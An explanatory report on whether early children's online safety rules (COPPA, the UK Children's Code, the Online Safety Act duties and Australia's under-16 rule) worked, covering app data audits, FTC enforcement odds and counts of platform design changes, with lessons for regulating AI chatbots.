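# Did early children's online safety rules work, and what does the record say about when to regulate AI?

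## The rules, their dates and what counts as working

Children's online safety rules are laws and codes that limit what websites, apps and games may do with users below a certain age. The United States adopted an early one, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), in 1998, when children online mainly used websites, chat rooms and email. Most of the others are much newer. Since 2021, the United Kingdom has regulated the design of services that children use, and since July 2025 it has also regulated the content those services show them. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to ban large social media platforms from letting under-16s hold accounts, and the UK plans its own ban for 2027.

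These laws contain four kinds of rules. Parental consent rules govern the collection of children's data. Design rules govern how a product works (its default settings, feeds and contact options), but not who may use it. Content duties require services to keep certain material away from children, and minimum-age rules bar services from giving accounts to people below a set age. Governments are now writing rules for AI chatbots, including AI companions, which people use for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Evidence of harm from these products is still limited, so the record of the older rules is about the closest thing legislators have to a test of the new ones.

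### COPPA: consent for data

Forty staff members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, spent two weeks in March 1998 reviewing more than 1,400 commercial websites, 212 of them aimed at children. The FTC reported that 89% of the children's sites collected personal information directly from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. That September, the agency's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told a Senate committee in *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998) that 23% of the children's sites advised children to ask a parent first, and 1% obtained a parent's permission before collecting anything. One site had asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts and whether their parents owned mutual funds, apparently as a condition of entering a contest. It then posted the winners' full names, ages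 and home towns.

The survey covered what sites collected and disclosed, but staff did not check what happened to the data afterwards. Pitofsky mentioned attempted password thefts and adults' advances in children's chat rooms, but conceded that there was "little evidence directly linking commercial data collection to these problems". The case for a law was instead that sites were taking a decision away from parents and teaching children to confide in strangers, and that the FTC's existing power over unfair or deceptive practices might not cover all of this. Congress passed COPPA, the oldest of these laws, within weeks, before anyone had shown much harm.

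The FTC turned the Act into a detailed regulation, the COPPA Rule, which took effect on 21 April 2000. It binds commercial services directed to children under 13 and general-audience services that have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's personal information. These services must tell parents what they collect, get parents' verifiable consent before collecting it, let parents see and delete the data, and keep it secure. They may not require a child to give more information than is needed to take part in a game or receive a prize.

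The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, as it currently appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out how operators get a parent's consent. When a child tries to sign up, the operator may take a parent's email address or phone number only to ask for consent, and sends a notice of what data it wants to collect, how it would use the data and who else would receive it. The parent then consents by a method "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology" to ensure that the person answering is the parent. The method can be a signed form, a card payment that triggers a notice to the account holder, a call to trained staff, a check of official identity papers, or a match between an identity photo and a picture of the parent's face. An operator that does not disclose the data may instead use an email or text message and a follow-up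 confirmation. If no parent consents within a reasonable time, the operator must delete the contact details.

Verifiable consent is a nuisance for families. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a think tank, described parents who often did not know what it was or why it was required, and whose children wanted permission while the parents were cooking, driving or working.

The actual-knowledge test lets a general-audience service avoid the whole procedure. The FTC's advice to businesses says that an operator has actual knowledge if it asks for, and receives, information that reveals a user's age, such as a birth year or school grade. The operator has no duty to investigate. A ten-year-old who enters a false birth year therefore gets none of the law's protection, even though the service has complied. In an early report to Congress, the FTC wrote that the spread of general-audience sites that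 might appeal to children highlighted the need for tools such as age verification. Yet when commenters on the latest revision proposed that mixed-audience services verify the ages users declare, the agency declined because, according to its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the record did not contain enough evidence to assess the benefits and burdens.

The FTC has amended the Rule twice. It opened a review in 2010 because children had started using mobile devices and social networks, and the resulting changes took effect on 1 July 2013. They extended the definition of "personal information" to include photographs, recordings of a child's voice, location, and the persistent identifiers (IP addresses, device numbers) that let a company recognise a user across sites. The FTC said the changes also closed a loophole that had allowed children's apps to let outside companies collect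 data through plug-ins without asking parents.

The second revision took much longer. The FTC invited comments in July 2019, published final amendments on 22 April 2025 and gave operators until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. Operators now need separate consent before they pass a child's data to third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising, unless the service cannot work without the transfer. They may not keep data indefinitely, and the Rule now covers biometric identifiers such as faceprints. The FTC also proposed limiting push notifications to children without parental consent, which was probably the closest COPPA has come to a rule about design. It dropped that proposal but said it was still concerned about techniques that keep children online.

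The FTC enforces the Rule. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* sets the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, so the total grows quickly for a service with many users, according to Mondaq's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now In Full Effect*.

### The Children's Code: design

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, applies to most commercial online services that children, meaning anyone under 18, are likely to use, even if the company doesn't want them there or know that they are children. Parliament required the Code in section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, according to the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) from DCMS, the government department in charge. Companies had a transition year, which ended in September 2021. According to the *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code* from the regulator, the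 Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Code covers services such as social media, games, search engines, streaming services, online shops and connected toys, including those of foreign companies that process British children's data.

Under the Code, a company that does not know which of its users are children can either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty that fits the risk or apply the standards to all users.

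*Age appropriate design*, the ICO's code, sets 15 standards, and the strongest ones concern defaults. Privacy settings must be high by default. Location tracking and profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like or do, must be off by default. Services may not nudge children into giving unnecessary data or weakening their settings. These are default protections, which work without any action by a child or parent. The code also provides for user tools such as parental controls, which protect only the families that switch them on.

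The Code has weaknesses. A company may choose a different default if it can show a "compelling reason", and a child may change the setting afterwards. Because the Code interprets data protection law, it covers a recommendation feed only through the feed's use of data. A company may profile a child if it has measures to prevent harmful effects, such as a stream of content that damages the child's health.

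The ICO enforces the underlying data protection law and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 5 February 2026, that law has itself required services to take account of "children's higher protection matters" in their design, according to the official business guidance *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. The ICO's *Using children's information* advises that a company that already follows the Code is likely to satisfy the new duty.

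### The children's safety duties: content

The children's safety duties in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 deal with what children see. White & Case's *UK Online Safety Act* explains that they apply to search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people may come across what others have shared, if significant numbers of children use them or are likely to. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online age checks and children's safety measures must be in place* (2025), services had to assess by April 2025 whether children could access any part of them. If children were likely to, the service had to assess the risks to them and have protective measures running by 25 July 2025.

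Ofcom, the communications regulator, describes more than 40 such measures in its codes. City AM's *Rules to keep children safe online finalised by Ofcom* mentions age checks by face estimation, credit card or digital identity, and the removal of harmful material on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. Biometric Update's *UK online child safety rules finalized by Ofcom ahead of July deadline* reports that a service with a recommender system (software that picks what each user sees next) and a medium or high risk of harmful content must also filter that content out of children's feeds. The four kinds of rule therefore overlap, because meeting a content duty requires design work and relies heavily on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age beyond asking for it.

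Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A service that keeps refusing to comply could also be blocked in the UK.

### Australia's under-16 rule: minimum age

Section 63D of Australia's Online Safety Act requires an "age-restricted social media platform" to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, quotes the section in its *Notice requiring you to provide information* (2026), addressed to the streaming company Kick. eSafety's *Platforms on notice to comply with Social Media Minimum Age* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, X, YouTube, Kick and Reddit, and the list had grown to ten by 21 November 2025, according to McCullough Robertson's *World-first* (2025). eSafety (2025) considered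 Discord, Roblox, WhatsApp, Messenger and YouTube Kids, among others, to be outside the rule. This leaves room for displacement, in which children move from a regulated service to one that is unregulated or does not comply.

The rule took effect on 10 December 2025 and applies to both existing and new accounts. It does not prescribe a single technology. *The age of reason(able steps)* (Rychkova, Adler and colleagues, 2025) explains that what counts as reasonable depends on the method and the systems that support it. Gadens' *No likes before sixteen* stresses that platforms, not parents or young people, are responsible for complying. Section 63D concerns accounts, so a platform does not breach it by showing public videos to a 14-year-old who has not logged in.

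An Australian court can fine a company up to 150,000 penalty units, which eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* puts at A$54.6 million, up from A$49.5 million when the rule began. This maximum does not rise with a company's turnover, but the UK maximums can. A company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion faces a fine of up to £400 million for breaking the law behind the Children's Code and, if all its revenue qualifies, up to £1 billion under the children's safety duties.

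### Which rules came early

| Period | Products | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | Children's websites, chat rooms, email | Congress passes COPPA (1998); the COPPA Rule takes effect (April 2000) |
| 2003–2006 | MySpace (2003), Facebook (2004), YouTube (2005); Facebook introduces its News Feed and opens to anyone aged 13 or over (September 2006) | The FTC keeps the COPPA Rule unchanged (March 2006) |
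| 2007–2013 | iPhone (2007), Instagram (2010), Snapchat (2011) | Amended COPPA Rule takes effect (July 2013) |
| 2016–2018 | Instagram moves from chronological to ranked feeds (2016); TikTok launches outside China (2017) | UK Parliament orders a design code (2018) |
| 2021–2023 | Character.AI and ChatGPT open to the public (2022) | Children's Code transition ends (September 2021); Online Safety Act passes (2023) |
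| 2025–2026 | AI chatbots and companions in wide use | Children's safety duties (July 2025); Australian under-16 rule (December 2025); amended COPPA Rule binds in full (April 2026) |

COPPA was in force three years before MySpace launched and seven before the iPhone, making it the only one of the four rules that was early by that measure. The Children's Code took full effect 15 years after Facebook introduced News Feed, and Australia's rule came 21 years after Facebook launched.

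Whether a rule was early depends on the product. COPPA was late for the children's websites of 1998, most of which were already collecting data. The Children's Code was late for social media and slightly early for chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared 14 months after the transition year ended. Regulators also had chances to catch up, but in March 2006, when MySpace and Facebook were already running, the FTC announced the "retention of rule without modification" in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2006).

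The dates of these four laws make it hard to draw lessons about timing. The early one, COPPA, covered data, while the rules on design, content and age all came after social media had matured. If COPPA did little about the harms of social media, legislators may have acted too soon, before they could see the product, or they may have regulated consent when they should have regulated design. We can't tell which from these four laws, because none of them is an early design rule.

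### Four levels of success

People who say that a rule worked, or failed, often mean different things. There are four levels at which it can succeed.

- **Compliance.** Companies do what the rule requires: they ask for consent, change defaults, filter feeds or close accounts.
- **Use.** Children behave differently. Fewer of them hold accounts below the minimum age, say, or they spend less time on a service.
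- **Exposure.** Children meet less of the risk itself, such as messages from unknown adults, self-harm content or the sale of their data.
- **Wellbeing.** Children are better off, with less distress, better sleep or fewer injuries.

A rule can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A platform can comply with COPPA by turning away everyone who admits to being under 13, while children who lie about their age keep using it. A child's use of a service despite a rule meant to prevent it is called circumvention. Use can change without reducing exposure, for example if a child who loses an Instagram account moves to a service with weaker moderation. Exposure can fall without improving wellbeing, either because something other than the content made the child unhappy or because the rule also cut the child off from friends.

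An invented example shows how a rule can close most children's accounts and still barely change their average wellbeing. Suppose 100 children under 16 hold accounts on a platform, and it closes 60 of them. Thirty of those children sign up again with a false age, and 15 move to a service outside the rule. The platform can report that it closed most of the accounts, but only 15 children have left social media. If leaving raises a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), and nothing changes for the others, the average for the whole group rises by 0.03. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting that change would take about 44 times as many children as detecting a change of 0.2. A survey that finds no change in wellbeing may therefore be too small to detect one.

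A rule also doesn't have to succeed at each level to succeed at the next. A design rule can reduce children's exposure without reducing their use of a service, for example if private accounts keep strangers out, so it would be odd to mark the Children's Code down because screen time did not fall. Congress meant COPPA to put parents in control of their children's data, so it is a little unfair to judge the law by adolescent mental health, though it can fail by its own standard too.

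### What would have happened otherwise

At any of these levels, saying that a rule had an effect means that what happened differs from what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe that second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and most of the disagreement about results is about how well they did so.

A simple comparison of before and after assumes that nothing else would have changed. With children's technology that is rarely plausible: new apps appear, fashions shift, and companies alter their products under pressure from newspapers, advertisers and courts as well as regulators. A better estimate uses a group that the rule did not touch. If $A$ is the outcome in the place with the rule and $B$ the outcome in a similar place without it, then

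$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose the share of 14-year-olds with an account falls from 60% to 50% in a country with a new rule, and from 60% to 54% in a neighbouring country without one. The estimated effect of the rule is then a drop of four percentage points, rather than the ten from a before-and-after comparison in the first country alone. This estimate is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the rule.

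That condition is harder to meet with rules for online services than with, for instance, a rule about school meals. A company may find it cheaper to change a default worldwide than for one country. Children in the comparison group then get the protection too, and the estimate of the rule's effect comes out too low. Companies also change products before a deadline, as the Children's Code gave them a year to do, so a baseline from those months already contains part of the effect. COPPA is the hardest case because it took effect across the whole United States at once, before the products that now worry parents existed. The FTC's 1998 survey is useful, but it recorded the conduct of websites and gives no baseline for how the children who used them were faring.

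## Technical audits of the data that children's apps collect

Of the four levels of success, compliance is the easiest to measure, because researchers can install an app, use it roughly as a child might and record what it sends. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) did this in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* with 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps for Android phones. All were in Designed for Families, a programme in Google's app store that requires developers to affirm that their apps comply with COPPA, so any violation the audit found would also contradict the developer's own affirmation.

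### How the 2018 audit worked

The team modified Android on its test phones to log every attempt by an app to read protected information, such as the phone's location or its owner's contacts. It also routed all internet traffic through a monitoring program on the phone. The program could also read most encrypted traffic, because the team had installed a security certificate that made apps accept the monitor as a legitimate destination.

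Each app then ran for ten minutes while the Monkey, a testing tool that comes with Android, tapped and swiped at random. The team tested about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones. It then searched the recorded traffic for details it already knew about each phone: its serial number, advertising ID, phone number, email address, coordinates and wifi router. Some companies disguised the data they sent. StartApp, an advertising firm, scrambled location data with a key that contained the word "encryptionkey". The researchers had to work out such schemes by hand before they could search the disguised data.

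In a trial on 401 apps, the Monkey's random tapping missed 39% of the screens and 34% of the data flows that a human tester found. It is also unlikely to get past a login page or a parental gate. The human tester missed 9% of the screens and 20% of the data flows that the Monkey found. The audit could therefore miss transmissions, but it logged only data that left the phone, so its counts are a lower bound.

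A program that taps at random cannot complete any of the consent methods that COPPA accepts, so the apps that sent personal information almost certainly did so without a parent's consent. Of these apps, 87% sent it at least once in the first 25 seconds after launch, before the Monkey had touched the screen.

Reyes and colleagues nevertheless wrote of "potential" violations, because the law has exceptions and traffic alone can't show whether they apply. A service may use a persistent identifier without consent to support its "internal operations", which include keeping the service running and showing contextual adverts, which are matched to the app rather than to the user's past behaviour. It may not use the same identifier to build a profile of the child. Both uses look identical in the traffic, and only the company receiving the identifier knows how it is used.

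### What the apps sent

The team saw 73% of the apps transmit sensitive data, and none of them had obtained verifiable parental consent. The share of apps in violation may be lower, because the internal-operations exception may cover many of the identifiers. Location has no such exception, and 256 apps (4.4%) collected location data or data sufficient to infer it. The team also found that 107 apps sent the phone owner's email address and ten sent the phone number. Some apps did more than one of these. In total, 4.8% of the apps shared location or contact details, which the team described as clear violations.

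A good part of the location sharing came from one developer, Tiny Lab. In the sample, 81 of its 82 apps shared GPS coordinates with advertisers. Its *Fun Kid Racing* app had between 10 and 50 million installations.

About 19% of the apps (1,100 apps, with about 1.6 billion total installations) sent identifiers to outside companies whose terms forbid the use of their code in children's apps. This is fairly good, though indirect, evidence of profiling. MoPub, an advertising company, barred apps that collect data from under-13s and stated in its privacy policy that it used data to infer people's interests. If 148 children's apps were sending identifiers to MoPub anyway, it was probably drawing inferences about children.

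The most common failing was sending personal information without standard encryption, which 40% of the apps did at least once, although COPPA requires reasonable security. By the researchers' count, roughly 57% of the apps had at least one problem that potentially violated the law. People usually quote that number, but it counts a missing security measure the same as the sale of a child's location. The 19% figure is more relevant to worries about advertisers following children, and the 4.4% figure to worries about strangers finding them.

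The audit measured compliance and the first step of exposure, not children's wellbeing. No child took part, and it contains no evidence that any child came to harm. The monitoring did not track data after it left the phone. An advertising company that receives a six-year-old's coordinates might sell them, use them to choose an advert or never look at them again.

### Why developers broke their promise

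Most developers use software development kits (SDKs), ready-made packages from other companies that show adverts, count users or report crashes. These packages can also collect data themselves. Serge Egelman, a co-author of the 2018 audit, reviewed his group's later research in the essay *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA* (Egelman, 2023). He attributed most of the privacy problems to this third-party code and to developers who misunderstood it.

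Many SDKs have a setting for children's apps that attaches a marker such as "COPPA=true" to the app's requests, and the recipient is then supposed to switch off profiling. Reyes and colleagues found 1,280 children's apps that sent data to Facebook. Only 75 sent the marker as true; 342 sent it as false, 836 never sent it and the rest were inconsistent. Libii, a games developer, sent "true" from one princess game and "false" from another, which looks more careless than deliberate. Such carelessness still made developers more money, because adverts based on profiles earn more than contextual ones.

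In *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, Alomar and Egelman (2022) collected 127 survey responses from app developers and conducted 27 interviews. In the first of their two surveys, 80% of 50 organisations said they were familiar with COPPA. The main problem was that developers didn't know what their own products did, rather than that they didn't know the law existed. Of the organisations that said they complied by collecting no data, 27% had apps that sent advertising IDs to outside companies. Of the 50, 36% said they obtained parental consent in all their children's apps, but the researchers found no verifiable consent mechanism in any app they tested, and some apps asked a simple arithmetic question instead.

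Many developers also took acceptance by the app store as proof that they had complied. One told the interviewers that "Google is checking and so the responsibility is on Google". The survey respondents were a small, self-selected group (50 of the 1,903 developers invited to the first survey), so the percentages are rough. But the developers who ignored the invitation were probably less conscientious than those who replied.

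The companies that received the data were in a better position to notice. Egelman pointed out that transmissions usually include the app's name, and that ironSource, an advertising company, denied knowing that it received children's data while it took data from developers with names like "GameForKids". The actual-knowledge test protects companies that overlook such signs. In New Mexico's case against Tiny Lab and several advertising networks, a federal court ruled in 2020 that a network is liable only if it has a direct and clear awareness that an app is directed to children, not if it merely should have known. Some app makers used a similar defence. In AppCensus' *Our children's apps aren't directed at children*, the audit team complained that many companies named in the 2018 paper had replied that their apps were not for children or that they did not know of any child users.

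### Certification

COPPA's "safe harbour" provision was meant to catch such mistakes. Under it, the FTC approves private organisations to review apps and websites against the organisations' own guidelines, and a company that passes faces more lenient enforcement. In an early report to Congress, the FTC called this a cost-effective way to promote compliance.

Reyes and colleagues identified 237 apps certified by the seven organisations then approved, and these apps behaved no better than the rest. Among the certified apps, 3.4% transmitted GPS coordinates, against 3.1% of the full sample, and 32.9% sent identifiers to companies that forbid children's apps from using their services, against 18.8% overall.

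These figures don't quite show that certification is useless, because the numbers are small and the certifiers differed. Ten of the 24 apps with a TRUSTe certificate sent location or contact details, compared with one of the 66 approved by the Children's Advertising Review Unit. Companies also choose whether to apply. If those with the most advertising and the most legal risk are more likely to apply, certified apps could look bad even if the review had improved them. Still, parents could learn almost nothing from a seal about what an app would send. FTC staff eventually prepared to recommend withdrawing approval from one programme, which left in 2021, according to the *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* (2022). The FTC announced that it had removed Aristotle from its approved list.

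### The odds of being caught

The FTC has never brought many COPPA cases. *Children's Privacy*, an archived list on the agency's website, shows about a dozen from April 2001 to January 2008. Egelman put the average over two decades at two enforcement actions a year. The first penalties were small. *History of COPPA & GDPR Violations*, a list kept by the certifier PRIVO, shows that the makers of Jolly Time popcorn paid $10,000 in 2002.

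The best official figures cover May 2017 to May 2022, when the FTC had 80 formal investigations open and announced 11 cases. Ten were for breaking the COPPA Rule and one was for falsely claiming a safe harbour certificate. Enforcement, guidance for businesses and the review of the Rule together took the work of nine to eleven full-time staff.

Penalties rose in that period. Six of the ten cases ended with a penalty of at least $1.5 million, and the $170 million settlement with Google and YouTube in 2019 was the largest in COPPA's history at the time. Smaller companies often paid much less than the announced sum. HyperBeard, which makes children's games, agreed to a $4 million penalty but had to pay only $150,000. The company behind Recolor, a colouring app, had to pay $100,000 of a $3 million penalty.

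Recent cases have mostly involved large companies. The FTC and the Justice Department fined Microsoft $20 million over children's data collected through Xbox, according to *FTC cases thrust COPPA compliance into spotlight*, from the trade publication Compliance Week. Its index *All Children's Online Privacy Protection Act articles* also lists payments of $520 million by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, and more than $30 million by Amazon. Epic's total includes charges that it tricked players into purchases, and Amazon's includes a separate case about Ring doorbells, neither of which involved COPPA. In 2024 the government sued TikTok, and another Compliance Week index, *All COPPA articles*, lists a $10 million penalty that the FTC proposed for Disney.

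A rough calculation shows how little a typical app developer had to fear. Fifty-seven per cent of the 5,855 apps is about 3,300. In a similar sample from 2023, each developer had 2.2 apps on average, so those 3,300 would belong to about 1,500 developers. Suppose the FTC had aimed all of its COPPA Rule cases at this group, at two a year:

$$\frac{2 \text{ cases a year}}{1{,}500 \text{ developers}} \approx \frac{1}{750}\text{ a year}.$$

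On the same assumption, with 16 formal investigations a year, a developer's chance of facing one was about 1 in 100. For a developer who expected to pay as much as HyperBeard did if penalised, the average cost would have been about $200 a year, which a moderately popular game could earn back from adverts quite quickly.

The estimate depends heavily on who counts as a violator. If only the 4.8% of apps that shared location or contact details broke the law, the group shrinks to about 130 developers, and the yearly chance of a case rises to about 1 in 65. But the FTC also polices websites, iPhone apps and large platforms, so it could not have spent all its cases on these developers. Large companies were more likely to attract attention, and one case against an advertising company can affect many apps at once. For example, the FTC made OpenX, an advertising exchange, delete the data it had used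 for targeting and check repeatedly for children's apps.

Private lawsuits do not raise these odds. According to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026), state attorneys general can sue under COPPA but parents cannot. Developers seem to have judged the risk correctly. In Alomar and Egelman's second survey, 68% thought an investigation unlikely even if their apps had privacy problems, and respondents worried significantly more about removal from Google's store.

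### What had changed by 2023

Google had used that power by the time researchers repeated the audit. In *The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*, Alomar, Reardon and colleagues (2025) tested 7,377 children's apps between February and July 2023 using similar methods, again including ten minutes of random taps. Since 2018, Google had banned children's apps from collecting the advertising ID, restricted them to approved advertising SDKs and required developers to publish a label describing the data they collect.

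| Share of children's apps that | 2018 audit | 2023 audit |
|---|---|---|
| sent the phone's advertising ID | 59% | 8.8% |
| sent location coordinates | 3% | 0.1% |
| sent the owner's email address | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| sent personal data without encryption | 40% | under 1% |

Developers had also become better at using the settings for children. Among apps with the Unity advertising SDK, the share that correctly identified themselves as children's apps rose from 16.5% to 61%. The 57% figure is therefore several years out of date as a description of children's apps.

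Some problems remained. Of the apps that still sent personal data in their latest version, 61% had a missing or inaccurate privacy label. Of the apps that displayed Google's badge for following its family policies, 19% sent the advertising ID, and about half of these sent it only to a Google analytics address. About 28% of all apps sent a different identifier, which is unique to a single installation and so can't by itself be used to track a child across apps.

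The comparison is good but imperfect. The 2018 sample contained only members of Designed for Families, while the 2023 sample also included apps found by searching for words such as "toddler" and "alphabet". Some old apps had dropped out, partly because Google had stopped newer phones from installing software written for early versions of Android. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from neglected apps disappearing rather than from developers changing their apps.

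Alomar and colleagues credit Google's policies for this, and an audit of apps for the general public gives their view some support. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) examined Android apps that use an advertising-industry system for consent banners. In traffic from spring 2025, up to 66% of them shared the advertising ID without consent. That number should be much lower if apps in general had simply become more private. But there is no matching figure for the same kind of app in 2018, and apps with advertising banners are more likely than others to send advertising IDs, so the evidence is suggestive but weaker than a difference-in-differences estimate. Google's rules for children probably explain less of the growth in encryption, because encryption spread across the internet in those years.

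It is harder to say how much credit COPPA deserves. In 2018, when the law had been in force for 18 years, most of the apps subject to it were apparently breaking it. Alomar and Egelman cite a study by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which children's apps were more likely than general-audience apps to send data to third parties. That doesn't prove COPPA had no effect, because children's apps may depend more on advertising and might have collected even more data without the law. No audit can measure what they would have collected. The audits do suggest that the threat of an FTC case did not make small developers comply, and that a store that could remove their apps was much more effective. Yet Google might never have written its family policies without COPPA, since the policies tell developers to follow the law and Google had itself just paid the largest COPPA penalty.

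### Services for all ages, toys and chatbots

Children spend much of their time in products that are also for adults, where the app-store rules for children's apps have less effect. In *DiffAudit*, Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues (2024) examined six of these products: Roblox, Minecraft, TikTok, YouTube (with YouTube Kids), Duolingo and Quizlet. They created accounts for a child under 13, an adolescent and an adult on each service, manually used every feature they could, and compared the network traffic. They also recorded what each service sent before login, when it could not know the user's age and nobody had consented to anything.

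Before users logged in, all six services collected identifiers and personal information, and all but one shared such data with outside advertising and tracking companies. After login, the services treated the data of young users and adults in similar ways. This matters because a service that knows a user is nine cannot claim ignorance of the user's age. But it does not prove a violation, because the researchers classified the data by type and destination, could not decrypt all of the mobile traffic, and faced the same internal-operations exception as the 2018 team. Six services are also too few to estimate a rate for the industry, although they are among the most popular in the world.

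TikTok gives American children who enter their true age a different product, with no comments, messages, searches or posting. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2025), in *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids*, collected 485 different videos from it and judged, using COPPA's criteria, that 83% were not directed at children. Nine contained inappropriate material such as profanity. The researchers suspect that the product is so dull that it encourages children to lie about their age and use the ordinary app. This is plausible, but they watched videos and did not study any children. In its 2024 suit, the FTC alleged that even this restricted mode collected and shared children's data illegally, and that TikTok knew millions of children were using the ordinary version.

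The same methods work on other devices because they need only the outgoing traffic. Figueira and colleagues cite earlier research that found smart toys and voice assistants improperly collecting or sharing children's data. Chatbots are harder to audit. If a racing game sends data to an advertiser, an auditor can see the transmission and treat it as suspicious. With a chatbot, or a toy that contains one, the child's most sensitive information is the conversation, which has to go to the company for the product to work. An auditor can check whether the conversation is encrypted and whether the device also sends anything to third parties, but not how long the company keeps the conversation or whether it uses it to train a model.

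The FTC can demand answers to those questions. In a related case in 2022, it ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its Kurbo app had illegally collected from children under 13 and to destroy any algorithms derived from that data. Researchers could not have confirmed that the algorithms were destroyed by observing the app on a phone.

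## Counts of the design changes companies made

Researchers have mostly measured design, such as whether strangers can message a child or whether the next video plays automatically, by listing the changes that companies announced. Design is harder to measure than data sharing, where an auditor can watch a phone send a child's location to an advertiser.

The best-known list comes from the Digital Futures for Children centre, which the London School of Economics (LSE) runs with the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. The companies announced the most changes, 42, in 2021, the year the transition to the Children's Code ended.

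The people behind this count have a stake in the Code. Steve Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, which wrote the Code, and Baroness Kidron, who founded 5Rights, conceived it, according to Children and Screens, an American research institute. The list links to each announcement, so anyone can check it, but the claims about what caused the changes deserve more suspicion.

### How Wood made the list

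In late 2023 Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why. Eight replied, but they gave limited information. He therefore searched the four largest companies' websites for words such as "children", "safety" and "privacy", and looked for press articles. He counted any change to a service's design, operation or governance that was meant to improve children's privacy or safety. If one press release described five changes, he counted five. He then sorted the changes into four types.

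| Type | Example | Changes, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Default protection | New accounts start as private | 63 |
| User tool | Parental controls, comment filters | 37 |
| Information | Reminders to take a break | 21 |
| Support | A way to report a post about eating disorders | 7 |

Meta announced 61 of the changes, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. Wood also coded each change by the risk it addressed. Content was the most common risk, with 56 changes, while 16 changes dealt with contact from other people and only four with users' own conduct, such as bullying.

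The counts give every change equal weight. Meta's 61 changes include adding "kindness stickers" to Messenger Kids, which counts as much as making teenagers' accounts private. A service for removing intimate images counts once for its launch and again for its expansion into more languages. A company that has many products and announces changes often will also score higher than a company with one app that was fairly safe to begin with. Wood warned that the number of announcements does not measure compliance or safety. The count also omits changes, some of them major, that companies described to the researchers but had never made public.

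Children and Screens counted 91 changes to YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search after the Code. Wood checked his own list against this one and found only a few changes to add. The two lists must overlap heavily, so adding their totals would count many changes twice.

### What the companies changed

**Private accounts.** From July 2021, Instagram gave everyone under 16 (under 18 in some countries) a private account when they joined. Teenagers who already had public accounts could keep them. YouTube made the most private setting the default for videos uploaded by 13- to 17-year-olds.

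**Contact.** In 2021 Instagram stopped adults over 19 from sending private messages to teenagers who didn't follow them. In January 2024 it turned off messages to teenagers from anyone they didn't follow or weren't connected to, including other teenagers. Snap began requiring more friends in common before recommending a child's account to someone.

TikTok announced in August 2021 that it would stop sending push notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10 p.m. YouTube turned off autoplay and turned on bedtime reminders for under-18s. In 2024, Instagram added a prompt for teenagers who had spent more than ten minutes on the app late at night.

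**Advertising.** In 2021 Meta limited advertisers to targeting teenagers by age, gender and location, and in 2023 it removed gender. By then all four companies had stopped using profiles to target adverts at children.

These are real changes to the product, and several follow the Code's wording almost exactly. But they protect only children whom a service recognises as children, and Wood found just four announcements about age assurance in the whole period. The companies had little reason to hurry. Wood cites an estimate that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from adverts shown to Americans under 18.

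### Did the Code cause the changes?

The timing of the changes is the main evidence that regulation prompted them. Before 2021, companies had mostly announced user tools. They announced 12 of the 63 default protections before 2021 and 25 during 2021, and by Wood's account 21 of the changes that year came in the summer or early autumn. We would expect this timing if companies were preparing for a deadline on 2 September.

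Some executives also credited the Code with changes at their companies. TikTok's Theo Bertram told a committee of British MPs in September 2020 that the Code was "already changing our business operations", and Google told Parliament a year later that it had added protections to comply. But these were statements to legislators, some of whom were considering another law at the time. All four companies belong to NetChoice, a trade association that sued to block California's version of the Code.

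Wood found only five announcements that named a law. Four named the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans adverts to children based on profiling, and the fifth named an EU directive on video services. None named the Children's Code. Wood suggests that companies avoid crediting a law in case they encourage more laws, and concludes that the true effect of regulation is probably larger than his list shows. He may be right, but one would also expect the announcements not to mention laws if the companies had acted for other reasons.

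Publicity is one of many other possible reasons for the changes. In September 2021, the month the Code's transition period ended, *The Wall Street Journal* published Facebook's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls. In April 2024, Snap switched off a feature that ranked users' friends, after press reports that it made children anxious.

Enforcement elsewhere may also explain some of the changes. The list includes YouTube's requirement that creators label videos made for children, which came from Google's 2019 settlement under COPPA. Epic Games changed its default settings around the time of its settlement with the FTC. In 2023 the Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made children's accounts public by default.

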